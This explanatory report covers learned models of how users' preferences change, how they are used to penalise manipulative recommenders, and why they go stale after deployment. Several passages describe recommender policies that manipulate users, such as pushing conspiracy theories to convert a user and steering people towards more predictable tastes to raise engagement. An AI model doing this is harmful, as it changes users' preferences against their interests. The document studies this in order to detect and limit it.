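# How deployment makes learned models of user preference change go out of date

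## What is a model of how users' preferences change, and what is it for?

A preference dynamics model is a learned model that predicts what a person will prefer next from what they prefer now and what an automated system shows or tells them. Researchers have built such models mainly for recommender systems, the software that picks the videos, articles or products a user sees, and some now discuss them for chatbots and assistants. The motive is largely safety. A system whose score depends on users' clicks over many weeks can raise that score by changing what the users like. To detect or discourage such changes, its designers need to estimate how preferences would change with and without the system. They base this estimate on records of past users, so its accuracy depends on how closely those users resemble the ones the system later serves.

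### Where preferences stand and where they go

Take a cooking-video app and one of its users, Ana, who mostly watches baking. An ordinary recommender contains a model of what Ana likes now: a high score for baking, a low one for barbecue. Such a model can be excellent and still hold no information about what a month of barbecue videos would do to her taste. A preference dynamics model covers that second matter. It estimates

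P(next state | current state, system's action),

the probability of each state Ana might be in next, given her state today and the videos the app puts in front of her. "State" is a wider word than "preferences" because other things about her, such as what she expects the app to offer tomorrow, can affect where her tastes go.

The app's policy is the rule it uses to choose videos. The people who run the app cannot observe Ana's preferences, because their logs record only what the app offered and what she clicked. They therefore need a choice model, which is an assumed link between liking and clicking. For example, they might assume that the more she likes a video, the more often she clicks it, though not every time. Ana might also come to like barbecue more in June whatever the app does. The baseline shift is the change that would have happened without the app's influence, and it is the standard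 for judging the change the app causes. Refitting the model means estimating it again on newer data. A model is stale if it fitted its users when it was trained but no longer fits the people it is applied to.

Keeping up with a changed preference is a different task from predicting the change. *HorizonBench* (2026), a test built from generated conversations, gives a language model a user's past conversations and checks whether it picks the response that suits the user's current preferences. Some of those preferences have changed since the user first expressed them, each because of a life event. An assistant could get every item right without estimating how its own replies affect the user.

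*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) formalizes preference change as part of a Dynamic Reward Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of a system acting step by step, has states, actions, a transition function that gives the probability of the next state, and one fixed reward function. In the dynamic version, the reward function has parameters θ, which represent whatever in the person affects their evaluations, and these parameters can change. The transition function is T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), so the system's action a helps determine both the next state s′ and the next parameter values θ′. A preference dynamics model estimates the θ part of T from data.

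Carroll and colleagues' smallest example involves a man, Bob, and a system that can either leave him alone or show him conspiracy theories, which turn him into a believer. Bob initially values the first showing at −100, but once he is a believer he values each later one at +100. If the system maximises the sum of the evaluations Bob makes at each step, the best policy for any horizon longer than two steps is to show him conspiracy theories every time. Even perfect knowledge of T would not settle which Bob the system ought to serve. Carroll and colleagues compared eight candidate objectives and found that each one either permits influence people would object to or is so cautious that doing nothing is the only optimal policy in many settings.

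### Learning the dynamics from logs

*Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) divides models of preference change into those with dynamics taken from psychology or the study of how opinions spread, and those with learned dynamics. The first group includes models of biased assimilation, in which people update towards views close to those they already hold. The paper's example of the second is *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022), whose method is the origin of the approach this report examines. Earlier simulation studies had specified users' dynamics by hand.

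The 2022 method represents a user's preferences at time t as a list of numbers, u, and each item of content as another list, x, of the same length. The value the user gets from engaging with an item is the sum of the products of matching entries in u and x. At each step, the policy offers a slate (a set of items) based on all earlier slates and choices. The user picks an item, and their internal state changes in a way that depends on the old state and the slate.

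The raw material is a log of slates and choices from people who used an earlier policy, or preferably several earlier policies. A neural network reads one user's history up to time t and outputs a belief about that user's next preferences, that is, a probability for each set of preferences they might have. The choice model then turns this belief into a prediction about behaviour:

P(next choice | next slate, history) = Σ over u of P(next choice | u, next slate) × P(u | history).

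Training compares the predicted choice with the one the user made and adjusts the network so that the model gives the actual choices a high probability. The training data contains no preferences. The network learns to estimate them only because those estimates, passed through the choice model, predict the user's clicks.

The method therefore depends heavily on the choice model, which it takes as known. Carroll and colleagues used a conditional logit, a standard model in economics. In it, the probability of picking an item grows exponentially with the item's value to the user, and a parameter β sets how consistent or random the picking is. They argue that assuming a known choice model is close to unavoidable. Algorithms exist that learn the hidden dynamics and their link to observed behaviour together, but the one they consider requires linear dynamics and a known number of hidden dimensions,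 and neither is plausible for people. The assumption matters because if Ana starts clicking on barbecue, her clicks alone may not be enough to tell whether her taste has changed or she has become less choosy about what she clicks.

Once trained, the network can forecast how a user's preferences would change under a policy that nobody has deployed. The procedure starts from the user's real history and computes the belief about their next preferences. It then draws a slate from the new policy, draws a simulated choice from the predicted probabilities, adds both to the history, and repeats. Averaging many runs gives the expected path of preferences under the new policy. A companion procedure estimates how the user's preferences would have developed if a different policy had been used from the start. A second network estimates the user's initial preferences from later behaviour, and a third simulates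 how they would have changed under the other policy. Both procedures may use histories unlike any seen in training, so the method works better with logs from many diverse policies.

### The same model as simulator and as penalty

The forecasts have two uses. The first is in reinforcement learning, which adjusts a policy by trial and error to increase its total reward. Trials with real users are slow, expensive and possibly harmful, so a learned model of users can take their place.

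The other use is to discourage manipulation, which requires the designer to say which changes in preference are acceptable. Carroll and colleagues chose some shifts they were prepared to trust, called them "safe", and penalised departures from them, without trying to define good and bad changes. Their first candidate is no shift at all, with the user's initial preferences as the baseline. They admit this is crude, since people change their minds for many reasons. Their second is the path the user's preferences would have taken under a recommender that picks content at random. Ideally, they would like to know how the preferences of someone with access to all content, and the capacity to take it in, would develop. Random recommendations are a stand-in that at least removes the recommender's steering.

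The distance from a safe path is the difference between two valuations of the same items. Suppose the app has turned Ana into a barbecue enthusiast. She values barbecue videos highly under her present preferences, but would value them little under the preferences she had in January or would have had with a random feed. The penalty is this difference summed over time. After some rearranging, the policy's objective becomes a weighted sum of the value of the user's choices under their current preferences, their initial preferences, and the preferences a random recommender would have produced. A policy scores well only if it leads people to things they would value under all three sets of preferences.

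This design is cautious, and it will sometimes penalize a policy for a change that was harmless or even welcome. During training in simulation, the learned model supplies the choices, the estimate of current preferences and the estimate of the baseline, so an error in the model directly affects the penalty.

### How the 2022 method was tested

Carroll and colleagues tested this only on simulated users, because they could look up a simulated user's preferences to check an estimate, which is never possible with a real person. The simulated users follow rules taken from a published economic theory of chosen preferences. Each user's taste is a direction on a circle, starting near 130 degrees. At every step, the user tends to drift towards tastes that they expect the coming feed to satisfy. Users choose less randomly when their taste is at 80 or 270 degrees, so a recommender that seeks engagement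 can get more of it from them there. Carroll and colleagues deliberately designed the users this way to give reinforcement learning something to exploit.

It did exploit them. Under a random recommender, most users drifted towards one of the two places. The unpenalised policy instead moved them away from where they started and concentrated them at the other.

The network learned from a dataset of 10,000 trajectories of length 10, with a quarter set aside for validation. The table shows the results for reinforcement learning, averaged over 1,000 trajectories. "Real" users are the simulated users, not the network's imitation of them. The first four columns of figures use the true dynamics, and the last recomputes the sum using only the learned model's estimates.

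| Policy | Value by current preferences | By initial preferences | By random-feed preferences | Sum, true dynamics | Sum, learned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpenalised, trained on "real" users | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 | 8.91 |
| Penalised, trained on "real" users | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 | 14.87 |
| Unpenalised, trained in the learned simulator | 6.40 | −1.24 | −1.83 | 3.36 | 7.17 |
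| Penalised, trained in the learned simulator | 5.48 | 5.61 | 4.43 | 15.52 | 15.15 |

The rise from 6.33 to 16.05 is large, but the penalised policy was trained on these same three quantities with equal weights, so the comparison scores it on its own objective. The more informative result is that a policy trained only on the learned model scored 15.52, almost as high as one trained directly on the users it would serve. In exchange, engagement fell moderately, from 7.49 to 5.28 or 5.48.

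As an instrument for evaluating policies, the learned model did less well. It put the unpenalised policy from the simulator at 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36, and it was also too generous to the other unpenalised policy. Its errors on the penalised policies were much smaller. In other words, it was least accurate, and in the flattering direction, about the policies that moved people furthest. It did rank penalised above unpenalised in both pairs, which is what a designer choosing between them would need. (It reversed the two penalised policies, though these lie close together.)

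The experimenters also tested the effect of errors in the choice model. When they gave the network a somewhat wrong version of β, its estimates of preferences stayed close to the best attainable, but larger errors gave worse results. Larger errors also made its predictions of choices less accurate, which matters in practice because real logs record choices but not preferences.

The same rules, with the same settings, governed the users who produced the training data, the users on whom the policies were trained and the users on whom the final scores were based. The network did have to make forecasts for policies it had not seen, although the logs included many near-random slates, which made the random-feed baseline easier to forecast. Each interaction also lasted only ten steps. The experiment is decent evidence that learned dynamics can carry over to a new policy, but it provides no evidence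 about whether they carry over to a different kind of user, or to users who have learned to respond to the system in a new way. Carroll and colleagues cautioned that they could not guarantee that the results would hold for real people, whose preferences depend on beliefs about much more than the contents of a feed.

### What has followed

Later work has mostly taken up the simulator and the penalty separately. Work on simulators now uses much more data. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation*, started with logs of about 636 million events from 2.5 million users of a Chinese short-video platform, and filtered them to 435,000 samples with histories 150 steps long. They trained a language model to read a user's history and predict the response to a proposed video, such as a like, share, favourite, dislike or comment.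 They then froze this model and used it to train a second, smaller model to recommend videos. The smaller model proposes several videos for the same history, the frozen model predicts a rating for each, and the ratings serve as rewards. Real logs can't show how the same user would have responded to each video at the same point, because seeing one video can change how the user responds to the next.

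The data in that work come from real people, which is a clear advance on 2022. But the model predicts feedback without separately estimating preferences, and the reward has no term for where the user's preferences end up. A policy trained this way has no built-in protection against the Bob problem, even if the model predicts ratings accurately.

*PsyBer-Agent* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives its simulated users a changing internal state, made up of three quantities that represent mental reserve, emotional satisfaction and the fit between content and self-image. A tiring item lowers the first, and the other two move part of the way towards a target that depends on the item just consumed. The researchers set these transition rules by hand and kept them fixed, but used real logs to train the part that decides what the user clicks. The 2022 work did the reverse, assuming how preferences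 lead to clicks and learning from data how preferences change. Zhang and colleagues state that the three quantities are computational constructs that nobody has checked against measurements of human psychology.

*Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (2024) strengthens the case for including preference dynamics in a penalty. It studies a recommender whose objective subtracts a term for harmful content. It shows that if preferences stay fixed, recommending the top-ranked items already gives the most clicks and the least harm, so the extra term may not change the best policy. The term starts to matter when recommendations can shift users' interests towards the recommended content. The analysis assumes a model of these dynamics chosen from earlier literature.

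Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, build on the Dynamic Reward framework and propose limiting influence instead of penalizing it. They require that the distance between expected preferences under the evaluated policy and under a baseline policy never exceed a set maximum, and that the sum of these distances over time stay within a budget. They leave the baseline open because what counts as ordinary development differs between settings; for an educational system, the right comparison might be a human tutor. Enforcing such a limit before deployment would require forecasting how preferences would change under both policies, which again takes a preference dynamics model.

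None of these later works fits a model of preference change to real people's data and then uses it to constrain a policy. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* mentions one other attempt to learn from data, by Wang and colleagues in 2023, which estimates a causal graph of what shapes preferences but focuses more on outside causes than on the recommendations. Kanwal and Tran write that preference evolution "must be learned rather than assumed", and they list this as an open problem in a research agenda.

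## Why can a model that was right before launch be wrong afterwards?

The simulated users in the 2022 experiment followed the same rules before and after the policy changed, but real users may not. When Ana's cooking app switches to a new policy, it may attract different people, or its existing users may respond to it differently. Either change can make a previously accurate model out of date, and the logs can look almost the same in both cases for the first few weeks.

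### Two ways to change an average

Suppose the app's users fall into types. The average response to what the app shows is then a sum:

average response = Σ over types of (share of type) × (response of type).

A change of population alters the share of users of each type but not how each type responds, while a change within users alters the responses themselves. Both can happen at once.

Suppose a user's taste moves toward what the app shows them, closing a fraction k of the remaining gap each week. Type A users move slowly, with k = 0.10, and type B users move quickly, with k = 0.30. Before launch, 80% of users are type A and 20% are type B, so the average k is 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.14. After launch, the developers measure a week of movement and find an average k of 0.24. The table shows two explanations that fit this figure exactly, assuming that everyone starts with the same gap and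 nobody leaves.

| Population | Share of A and B | k for A and B | Average k, first week | Average gap closed after ten weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before launch | 80% and 20% | 0.10 and 0.30 | 0.14 | 72% |
| After a change of population | 30% and 70% | 0.10 and 0.30 | 0.24 | 88% |
| After a change within users | 80% and 20% | 0.20 and 0.40 | 0.24 | 91% |

A second week of data hardly helps to distinguish the two cases, since the average gap closed is then 41.4% in one and 41.6% in the other. The difference grows later. By week ten the type B users have closed almost all of their gap, so the average depends mostly on the type A users, who still move at 0.10 if only the mix has changed. After twenty weeks, 3.7% of the original gap remains if only the mix has changed, and 0.9% if the users themselves have changed.

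A model that stores only the average also makes errors in this example. Before launch, a model with k = 0.14 for everyone predicts the average first week exactly, but it predicts that users will close 78% of the gap in ten weeks, when the true figure is 72%. Refitting k to 0.24 after launch corrects the one-week forecast but raises the ten-week forecast to 94%, which is too high under either explanation.

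If the developers can tell the types apart, one week is enough to distinguish a change of population from a change within users, because type A users will still be moving at 0.10 in the first case and at 0.20 in the second. A model that has the right k for each type can be corrected for a change of population by updating the share of each type, but reweighting can't correct it for a change within users, because its values of k are then wrong.

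Statisticians call it covariate shift when the mix of inputs changes but the relation between inputs and outcomes stays the same, and concept shift when that relation changes. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2026), a review of predictions that affect their own outcomes, gives a hospital example of each. A system that sorts patients by urgency may cause covariate shift by changing who turns up, without changing the link between symptoms and illness. A model that predicts readmission may cause concept shift, because staff may follow up the patients it rates as high-risk. If the follow-up works, patients with the same features become less likely to be readmitted.

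*Interpretable Model Drift Detection* (2025) points out that a covariate shift need not do much damage. The 2022 network, for instance, can in principle infer Ana's type from her past clicks. But a user who has just joined has few past clicks, so the network must rely on the mix of people in its training data. It will also have learned less about any type that was rare in that data. Its errors about type B users matter much more once that type grows from 20% of the population to 70%.

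### The Lucas critique

Economists analyzed a version of change within users half a century ago. At the time, they compared economic policies by simulating them in large statistical models fitted to past data. The Lucas critique, from Robert Lucas's *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), is that such comparisons could give policymakers no useful information, however well the models forecast. The models' equations summarize decisions by households and firms, who base them partly on what they expect to happen next. Those expectations depend on the policy in force. A new policy therefore changes the decisions and the equations that summarize them, so a relation estimated under one policy need not hold under another.

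Lucas examined a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. Hall and Jorgenson had estimated the effects of tax policies on investment, implicitly assuming that firms expected every tax change to be permanent. But a government that uses the credit to fight a recession intends it to be temporary, so that firms hurry to buy before it ends. Lucas calculated that a credit of a given size could have about seven times the effect if firms expected it to end rather than last. Under a more realistic pattern, with the credit off for five years on average and on for one, the ratio was about 4.5. Data from years when firms believed that tax changes were permanent would not show this larger effect.

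Something similar could happen with Ana. She may acquire a taste for barbecue if she expects to see it on the app all year, but may not bother if she thinks it is a passing theme. The same ten barbecue videos would then change her taste by different amounts under different policies, and a k estimated under the old policy would be wrong under the new one.

Accurate short-term forecasts don't show that a model can predict a policy's long-run effects. Lucas noted that forecasters kept their models accurate by adjusting them. For example, if recent predictions had been too high, they lowered the equation's constant by the average error. He compared this to a method that lets a model's parameters drift randomly over time and gives recent observations the most weight. Such a method can forecast the next quarter well, but its uncertainty about the long-run effects of a policy is infinite. Similarly,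 a preference dynamics model refitted every week might predict next week's clicks very accurately and still be useless for comparing two policies over a year, which a penalty on preference change requires.

Lucas thought that some policies could be evaluated. He proposed treating the parameters that describe people's behaviour as a function of the policy rule, and estimating that function from past data. He saw some hope for this when a policy change is fully discussed and understood, and much less when people have to work out the policy gradually from unexplained decisions. Recommender policies are mostly unexplained. Logs from several earlier policies, which are preferable for the 2022 method for other reasons, would also help to estimate the function, because they show how similar people respond under different rules.

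Later economists found a limit to the critique. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) recalls an argument by Leeper and Zha, and by Sims and Zha, that after a modest enough change the public would probably take a long time to learn that policy had changed. Old estimates can still be used in the meantime. This seems a reasonable defence of a preference dynamics model when developers make a small, unannounced change to an app. It is weaker for a long series of small changes in the same direction, which can add up to a large one. Lucas had already objected to relying on slow adjustment, because people react to some policies immediately and even a slow reaction has costs that the policymaker should count.

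A model that already takes the system's actions as an input can still become wrong after launch if people's responses to those actions change. Xu (2026), in *DSGE as a Structured World Model*, explains this for learned models of an economy. A model that has learned only how the economy moves from one period to the next while a given policy runs in the background becomes wrong under a new policy. If it has instead learned how the economy responds to each action, its user can feed in the new policy's actions and get correct predictions, provided that the response to each action has stayed the same. The 2022 network is of this second kind, since it takes the slates as inputs. But Xu adds that responses do change wherever people act on their expectations of the whole future policy. The response to a given action then changes with the policy, and more data collected under the old policy cannot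 show how.

Xu's experiments, all on simulated economies, give an idea of how large such errors can be. Learned models predicted familiar conditions with errors between about 0.004 and 0.08 on a normalized scale, but under extreme shocks the errors of the most flexible models reached 3 to 4. Where a new policy led to conditions outside the original training data, adding data generated under other policies and in rare conditions cut the errors by a factor of 10 to 280. Xu could generate as much of this data as needed from a correct set of equations for the economy, but nobody has such equations for the users of an app.

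### The distribution map

Machine learning researchers have since defined the data as depending on the model's predictions. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021) call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. For example, if a recommendation model predicts that a visitor will like a video and the site therefore displays it prominently, the visitor is more likely to watch it.

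Standard theory assumes that a model's data come from one fixed distribution. Perdomo and colleagues replace this with a distribution map, D(θ). Here θ stands for the parameters of the deployed model, not for anything in the user, as it did in the Dynamic Reward framework. D(θ) is the distribution of data that results from deploying the model with parameters θ. The quantity that matters after launch is the performative risk,

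PR(θ) = expected loss of model θ on data drawn from D(θ).

Before launch, developers can measure the model's loss only on D(φ), the data that some earlier model φ produced.

"Performative Prediction" gives an example, to which numbers are added here, of a model that becomes wrong just by being launched. A coin has a label X, either +1 or −1, and the model predicts heads with probability ½ + θX. The true chance of heads is ½ + μX + εθX, where μ is the label's own effect and ε is the strength of the model's influence. Suppose μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.25. With no model deployed, a coin labelled +1 lands heads 70% of the time, and the best fit is θ = 0.2, which correctly predicts 70%. Once this model is in use, the chance rises to 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 75%, so the model is off by five percentage points even though its developers made no mistake. Refitting the model changes θ, which changes the chance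 of heads again, though under some conditions the process settles down.

*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey of the field, splits the performative risk into the model's loss on present data and the change in that loss caused by deploying the model. This change can be negative, which means that deployment lowers the loss. A platform can improve its predictions by learning more about people, or by pushing them towards behaviour that is easier to predict, which the survey calls steering. So a model whose accuracy improves after launch has not necessarily learned more about its users. A platform could have steered the simulated users of 2022 in this way, because they chose less randomly when they had certain tastes.

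The map covers both changes of population and changes within users, because deployment can affect people's features as well as their outcomes. Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, carry the idea over to systems that act step by step. They describe recommenders as changing both the demographics of the users and the way users interact with the platform. In their framework the transition probabilities depend on the deployed policy π. For a preference dynamics model this means that

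P(next state | current state, action) becomes P_π(next state | current state, action).

The new expression, unlike the old one, allows a video's effect on a person to depend on which policy chose it.

The basic map is too simple to describe users, though, because it makes the data depend only on the model currently deployed. If the app deploys the same model in January and again in June, the map gives the same distribution of data both times, even though five months of using the app have probably changed its users. In *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments*, Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues (2024) therefore let the dynamics in each round depend on both the current policy and the previous round's dynamics. They give users of recommenders and chatbots as examples, since people tend to adapt to a change gradually. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner mention another extension,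 in which inaccurate predictions reduce trust in the model and so alter its later influence. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (2022) observes that the basic map also leaves out how a prediction becomes an action. Two apps could have the same estimate of Ana's tastes and use it to show her quite different videos.

### Drift or a missing variable?

These frameworks treat the dynamics as changing. Some of that change may be real, and some may appear only because the model leaves something out.

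Suppose that how quickly a type A user's taste moves depends on how much they trust the app:

k = 0.10 + 0.10 × trust,

where trust rises from 0 on the day they join to 1 after six months of good recommendations. A model with no variable for trust will fit new users well and then go wrong, and its developers will report that k has drifted from 0.10 to 0.20. In fact the rule that governs these users has been the same all along. With trust as part of the state, the model could have forecast the whole rise on the day they joined.

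Xu states this formally. A state is sufficient if, once you know it and the actions to come, knowing the rest of the history wouldn't improve your predictions. When a state isn't sufficient, the missing part of the history still affects what happens next, so the fitted dynamics will seem to change whenever that part changes. The same applies to a change of population. In the example with types A and B, the averaged model left out each person's type, which stays fixed, whereas trust grows.

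Adding a variable to the model's state helps only if the old data already cover the values it will take later, and if the developers can observe it or infer it from what they do observe. Adding the calendar date, for example, would remove drift by definition, because every change in users' behaviour would become a regular effect of the date. But the model still could not forecast anything new, because next June's date appears nowhere in its training data.

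Tenure is a rough substitute for trust, and it often meets both conditions. An app that has existed for two years has logs of people in their first week and in their twentieth month, so its developers can estimate how k varies between them, although the estimate is complicated because the long-standing users are the ones who chose to stay. The developers of a new app can't do this because nobody has used it for twenty months. The 2022 network had a similar limitation. It might infer something like trust without anyone naming it, but trust has little time to grow in ten steps.

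No data from before launch could have shown the remaining changes. These include the effects of longer use than anyone had reached, the responses of kinds of people who had never used the system, and reactions to a policy unlike any that users had met. Lucas allowed for this last case when he wrote that the novelty of a policy can make its effects difficult or perhaps impossible to assess. If a variable is missing, the developers can add it and refit the model on existing logs, but for new behaviour they have to wait for new data.

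### Change that would have happened anyway

News, the seasons and rival products, as well as the launch, affect what people like and which app they open. A rival barbecue app might take away the users who like barbecue most, and a heatwave might make the remaining users more willing to try barbecue. Lucas noted something similar about the economy, where some drift in the parameters has nothing to do with people adapting to policy, and gave technological change as an example.

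For a method that penalizes induced preference change, the cause of a change matters as much as its size, because change caused by outside events belongs in the baseline shift and should not be penalized. A model fitted to winter data could get the June baseline wrong even if the app influenced no one. Seasons recur, so a model with the month in its state can learn their effects from a few years of logs, but a news story or a new competitor may have no precedent in those logs.

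Ordinary tools for detecting drift raise an alarm when the data change, whichever of these causes is responsible. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) proposes an experiment to test whether the predictions themselves are a cause. For some incoming cases, the method assigns predictions according to a fixed pattern instead of using the deployed model, and it switches the pattern at regular intervals. If predictions affect which cases arrive later, certain kinds of cases should become more or less common depending on the prediction they received. Changes with outside causes should not follow the switches.

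In tests on synthetic data, the method usually detected such effects when they were strong or the intervals were long, and it raised false alarms in 0% to 20% of runs where the predictions had no effect. It also worked on three datasets with an artificially added effect. Because it counts which cases arrive, it is better suited to detecting changes in the population than changes in how the same person responds.

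To do that, the cooking app could keep a randomly chosen group of users on the old policy and compare how both groups' tastes develop. A heatwave would affect both groups, but the new policy would mainly affect the group using it, so the comparison would isolate the effect of replacing the old policy. It would not measure the effect of having a recommender at all, because the group on the old policy would also keep using the app and changing with it. In Gower-Winter and colleagues' tests, the method detected the deployed model's influence less often when the model handled more cases, so developers who want a clear answer must withhold the new model from a good share of their users.

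## When usage changes after launch, have people changed or have different people arrived?

The surest way to tell whether people have changed or different people have arrived is to withhold a new policy from some users at random, but companies mostly publish simpler figures, such as the share of conversations about work or the number of messages per user. These averages change when people join or leave, and when those who stay start behaving differently. Studies of three chatbots have tried to separate these causes. New arrivals seem to explain most of the change on Microsoft's Bing Copilot, while existing users seem to explain it on ChatGPT. The published figures for Anthropic's Claude fit either explanation. All three studies measure behaviour, such as the kind of task people bring, and not the preferences behind it.

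### Joiners, leavers and stayers

Suppose the share of clicks that go to barbecue videos on Ana's cooking app rises from 20% in January to 30% in June. Call the people who used the app in both months stayers, those who used it only in January leavers, and those who used it only in June joiners. The change in the average is then exactly

change = (stayers in June − stayers in January) + j × (joiners in June − stayers in June) + l × (stayers in January − leavers in January),

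where j is the share of June's users who are joiners and l is the share of January's users who left. Let both be one half. If stayers give barbecue 24% of their clicks in both months, leavers gave it 16% and joiners give it 36%, the average rises by ten points although no stayer has changed. Six of the points come from arrivals and four from departures.

This formula counts every user equally. Most published figures count conversations or messages instead, which gives heavy users more weight. Averages calculated that way can also change when some people use the product more often, even if they keep using it for the same things.

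### Bing Copilot in 2024

Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, had data on both individuals and the whole user base of Bing Copilot, Microsoft's search engine chatbot. They took conversations in the English-language interface from January to September 2024 and removed everyone who appeared before 1 April, so most of the remaining users were probably new. They drew two samples. One has about 1,000 conversations from each day between April and September, 175,061 in all, and shows how overall usage changed. The other has every conversation that 11,905 people held in those six months. It includes about 250 people who were active on one day, about 250 on two days, and so on up to 50 or more, so it has many heavy users even though they are rare. A language model labelled the purpose and subject of each conversation and judged whether the user's task was completed.

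Across all users, simple factual lookups fell from 62.4% of tasks in the first ten days to 49.2% in the last ten, and requests to open a particular website fell from 5.3% to 1.7%. More involved research rose from 12.7% to 19.2%, and text generation from 6.1% to 11.6%. Someone who saw only these figures would probably conclude that people were learning to give the chatbot harder work.

Individual people's usage changed much less than the population's. Hicke and Tomlinson divided each person's active days into quarters and compared the first quarter with the last. Messages became 6–10% more complex, judged by sentence length, and task completion rose by 0–2%. Among people active on ten days or fewer, no purpose became significantly more or less common. The corresponding changes in the whole population were about three times as large. The number of messages per conversation rose in the population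 but fell among people active on 11 to 25 days.

Usage differed mainly by when people joined. People active on only one to four days had little time to change, yet those who started later already behaved like the later population. The gap between light and heavy users was even larger, about ten times the size of the changes within individuals. People who later became heavy users already wrote more complex messages and brought more professional tasks in their earliest conversations.

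Departures may also have contributed. The daily sample excludes users from before April, so nearly everyone in it during the first days was a newcomer, and many of them would never return. By September it also included people who had kept coming back, who hold more conversations. This would have moved the averages towards the habits of heavy users even if the newcomers of April and September had been identical. The comparison of short-lived users shows that the newcomers did differ, but Hicke and Tomlinson do not separate the effect of arrivals from the effect of the build-up of returning users.

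If preferences behaved like these habits, a preference dynamics model's estimates of how each type of user responds would stay right, and its developers would mostly need to update the mix of users. But the labels are too coarse to show whether preferences do behave this way. Ana could ask a chatbot for recipes all year while her taste moved from baking to barbecue, and every conversation would get the same label. An average can also stay flat while half the users move one way and half the other, as Hicke and Tomlinson point out. One of their results suggests that this may have happened. Copilot users had 10–30% fewer distinct purposes and subjects in the last quarter of their histories than in the first. If they narrowed their use in different directions, the averages would hardly change.

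Comparing quarters could also miss early learning. Prompting habits seem to form in the first few conversations, but for someone active on 40 days, the first quarter covers ten days, so any early adaptation would happen within it. The completion figures deserve little weight, because two human annotators agreed on only 62% of the labels, and conversations marked incomplete often had no task (the user had just typed "Hi", for instance). The study also used chatbots from 2024 and followed nobody for longer than six months. It is good evidence that usage can shift a lot while individuals change little on average, but it can't show that people's tastes stayed the same.

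### Public logs come from unusual users

Researchers outside the large companies rarely have logs like Microsoft's. Many use WildChat, a public collection of conversations from people who received free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for sharing their data. Hicke and Tomlinson repeated their analysis on WildChat and found that its users most resemble the heaviest users of Copilot. They measured this with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. In the purposes of their conversations, WildChat users diverged from light Copilot users by 0.34 and from heavy ones by 0.26. In subjects, they diverged by 0.28 and 0.19. Even WildChat's light users devoted 14.5% of their conversations to programming and 21.6% to creative writing, compared with 5.1% and 3.5% for light users of Copilot.

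The share of research tasks also moved in opposite directions, halving in WildChat from 22.7% to 11.3% while rising on Copilot. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia*, a 2026 analysis, also suggests that WildChat is unusual. It classed 61.1% of 37,845 Australian WildChat conversations as work-related, compared with 37.3% in OpenAI's global figures, although some of that gap may be due to Australia rather than WildChat.

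Two other features make WildChat a poor source for studying preference dynamics in particular. About 39% of its conversations begin with a template that recurs at least 100 times, which suggests that programs were sending the same instructions with different data, so there may be no person behind these conversations whose tastes could change. WildChat also identifies people only by a scrambled internet address. After Hicke and Tomlinson removed addresses that many people probably shared, they had 2.5 million conversations from 1.8 million addresses, or about 1.4 each. A preference dynamics model learns from long histories, and most of these addresses have very short ones. A model fitted to this collection would be out of date as soon as anyone applied it to the users of an ordinary chatbot.

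### How departures change the mix

Companies call the loss of users churn. When some kinds of user leave faster than others, the result is selective retention: the people who remain are not typical of those who joined. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, gave a simple model of it. For each group of users,

users next period = users now × retention rate + arrivals.

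The retention rate falls as the group's loss rises, that is, as the deployed model makes larger errors for its members. In one version, users leave in proportion to the errors they meet, so a model that is wrong 10% of the time for a group loses 10% of that group each period. If the retention rate stays constant, the group settles at the size where departures equal arrivals:

eventual size = arrivals ÷ (1 − retention rate).

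Suppose the cooking app starts with 500 users of type A and 500 of type B, and 50 of each type join every month. Each month the app keeps 90% of its type A users and 70% of its type B users. Type A stays at 500, because 50 people leave and 50 arrive. Type B falls to 400 after one month, 281 after three and 171 after a year, and settles at about 167. The mix goes from even to 75% type A and 25% type B, even though equal numbers of each type keep joining and no user changes type.

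The shift also changes how quickly preferences move on average if the two types respond to the app at different speeds. If type A is again the slow type (k = 0.10) and type B the fast type (k = 0.30), the average k falls from 0.20 to 0.15. A model that stored only the first average would overestimate how quickly the app changes its users.

The retention rates in this example are fixed, but in Hashimoto and colleagues' full model they change because developers repeatedly refit the deployed model to the remaining users. For example, one group might want a prediction of −1 and the other +1, while the model must give everyone the same number. With equal groups the best number is 0, and under the retention rule in the paper's example about 37% of each group stays. If the second group happens to grow to 55% of users, the best number becomes 0.1. Retention then rises to 44% for the larger group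 and falls to 30% for the smaller one, so the next refit moves the prediction further towards +1.

This can happen even if the model starts out equally accurate for both groups. In a simulation with two groups of equal size, small random differences in accuracy grew until, after 500 rounds, almost no users from one group remained. Both groups stayed when Hashimoto and colleagues used a training method that gives extra weight to the examples with the largest errors.

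The researchers also tested the new training method with crowd workers, who retyped tweets using an autocomplete system and then said whether they would keep using it. Among workers who had tweets in African-American English, the dialect the system handled less well, the new method raised the share who said they would continue from about 0.7 to 0.85. By the formula above, that would double the group's eventual size. But these were survey answers, and the researchers simulated the later changes in population because a full online experiment would have cost too much.

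In *Dynamics of Learning under User Choice* (2026), each user has a favourite platform for reasons unrelated to the quality of its model, but sometimes chooses the platform whose model suits them best. A platform's data therefore come from its loyal users and from people it currently serves better than its rivals do. This mix can change when a competitor improves its model, even if the platform itself does nothing.

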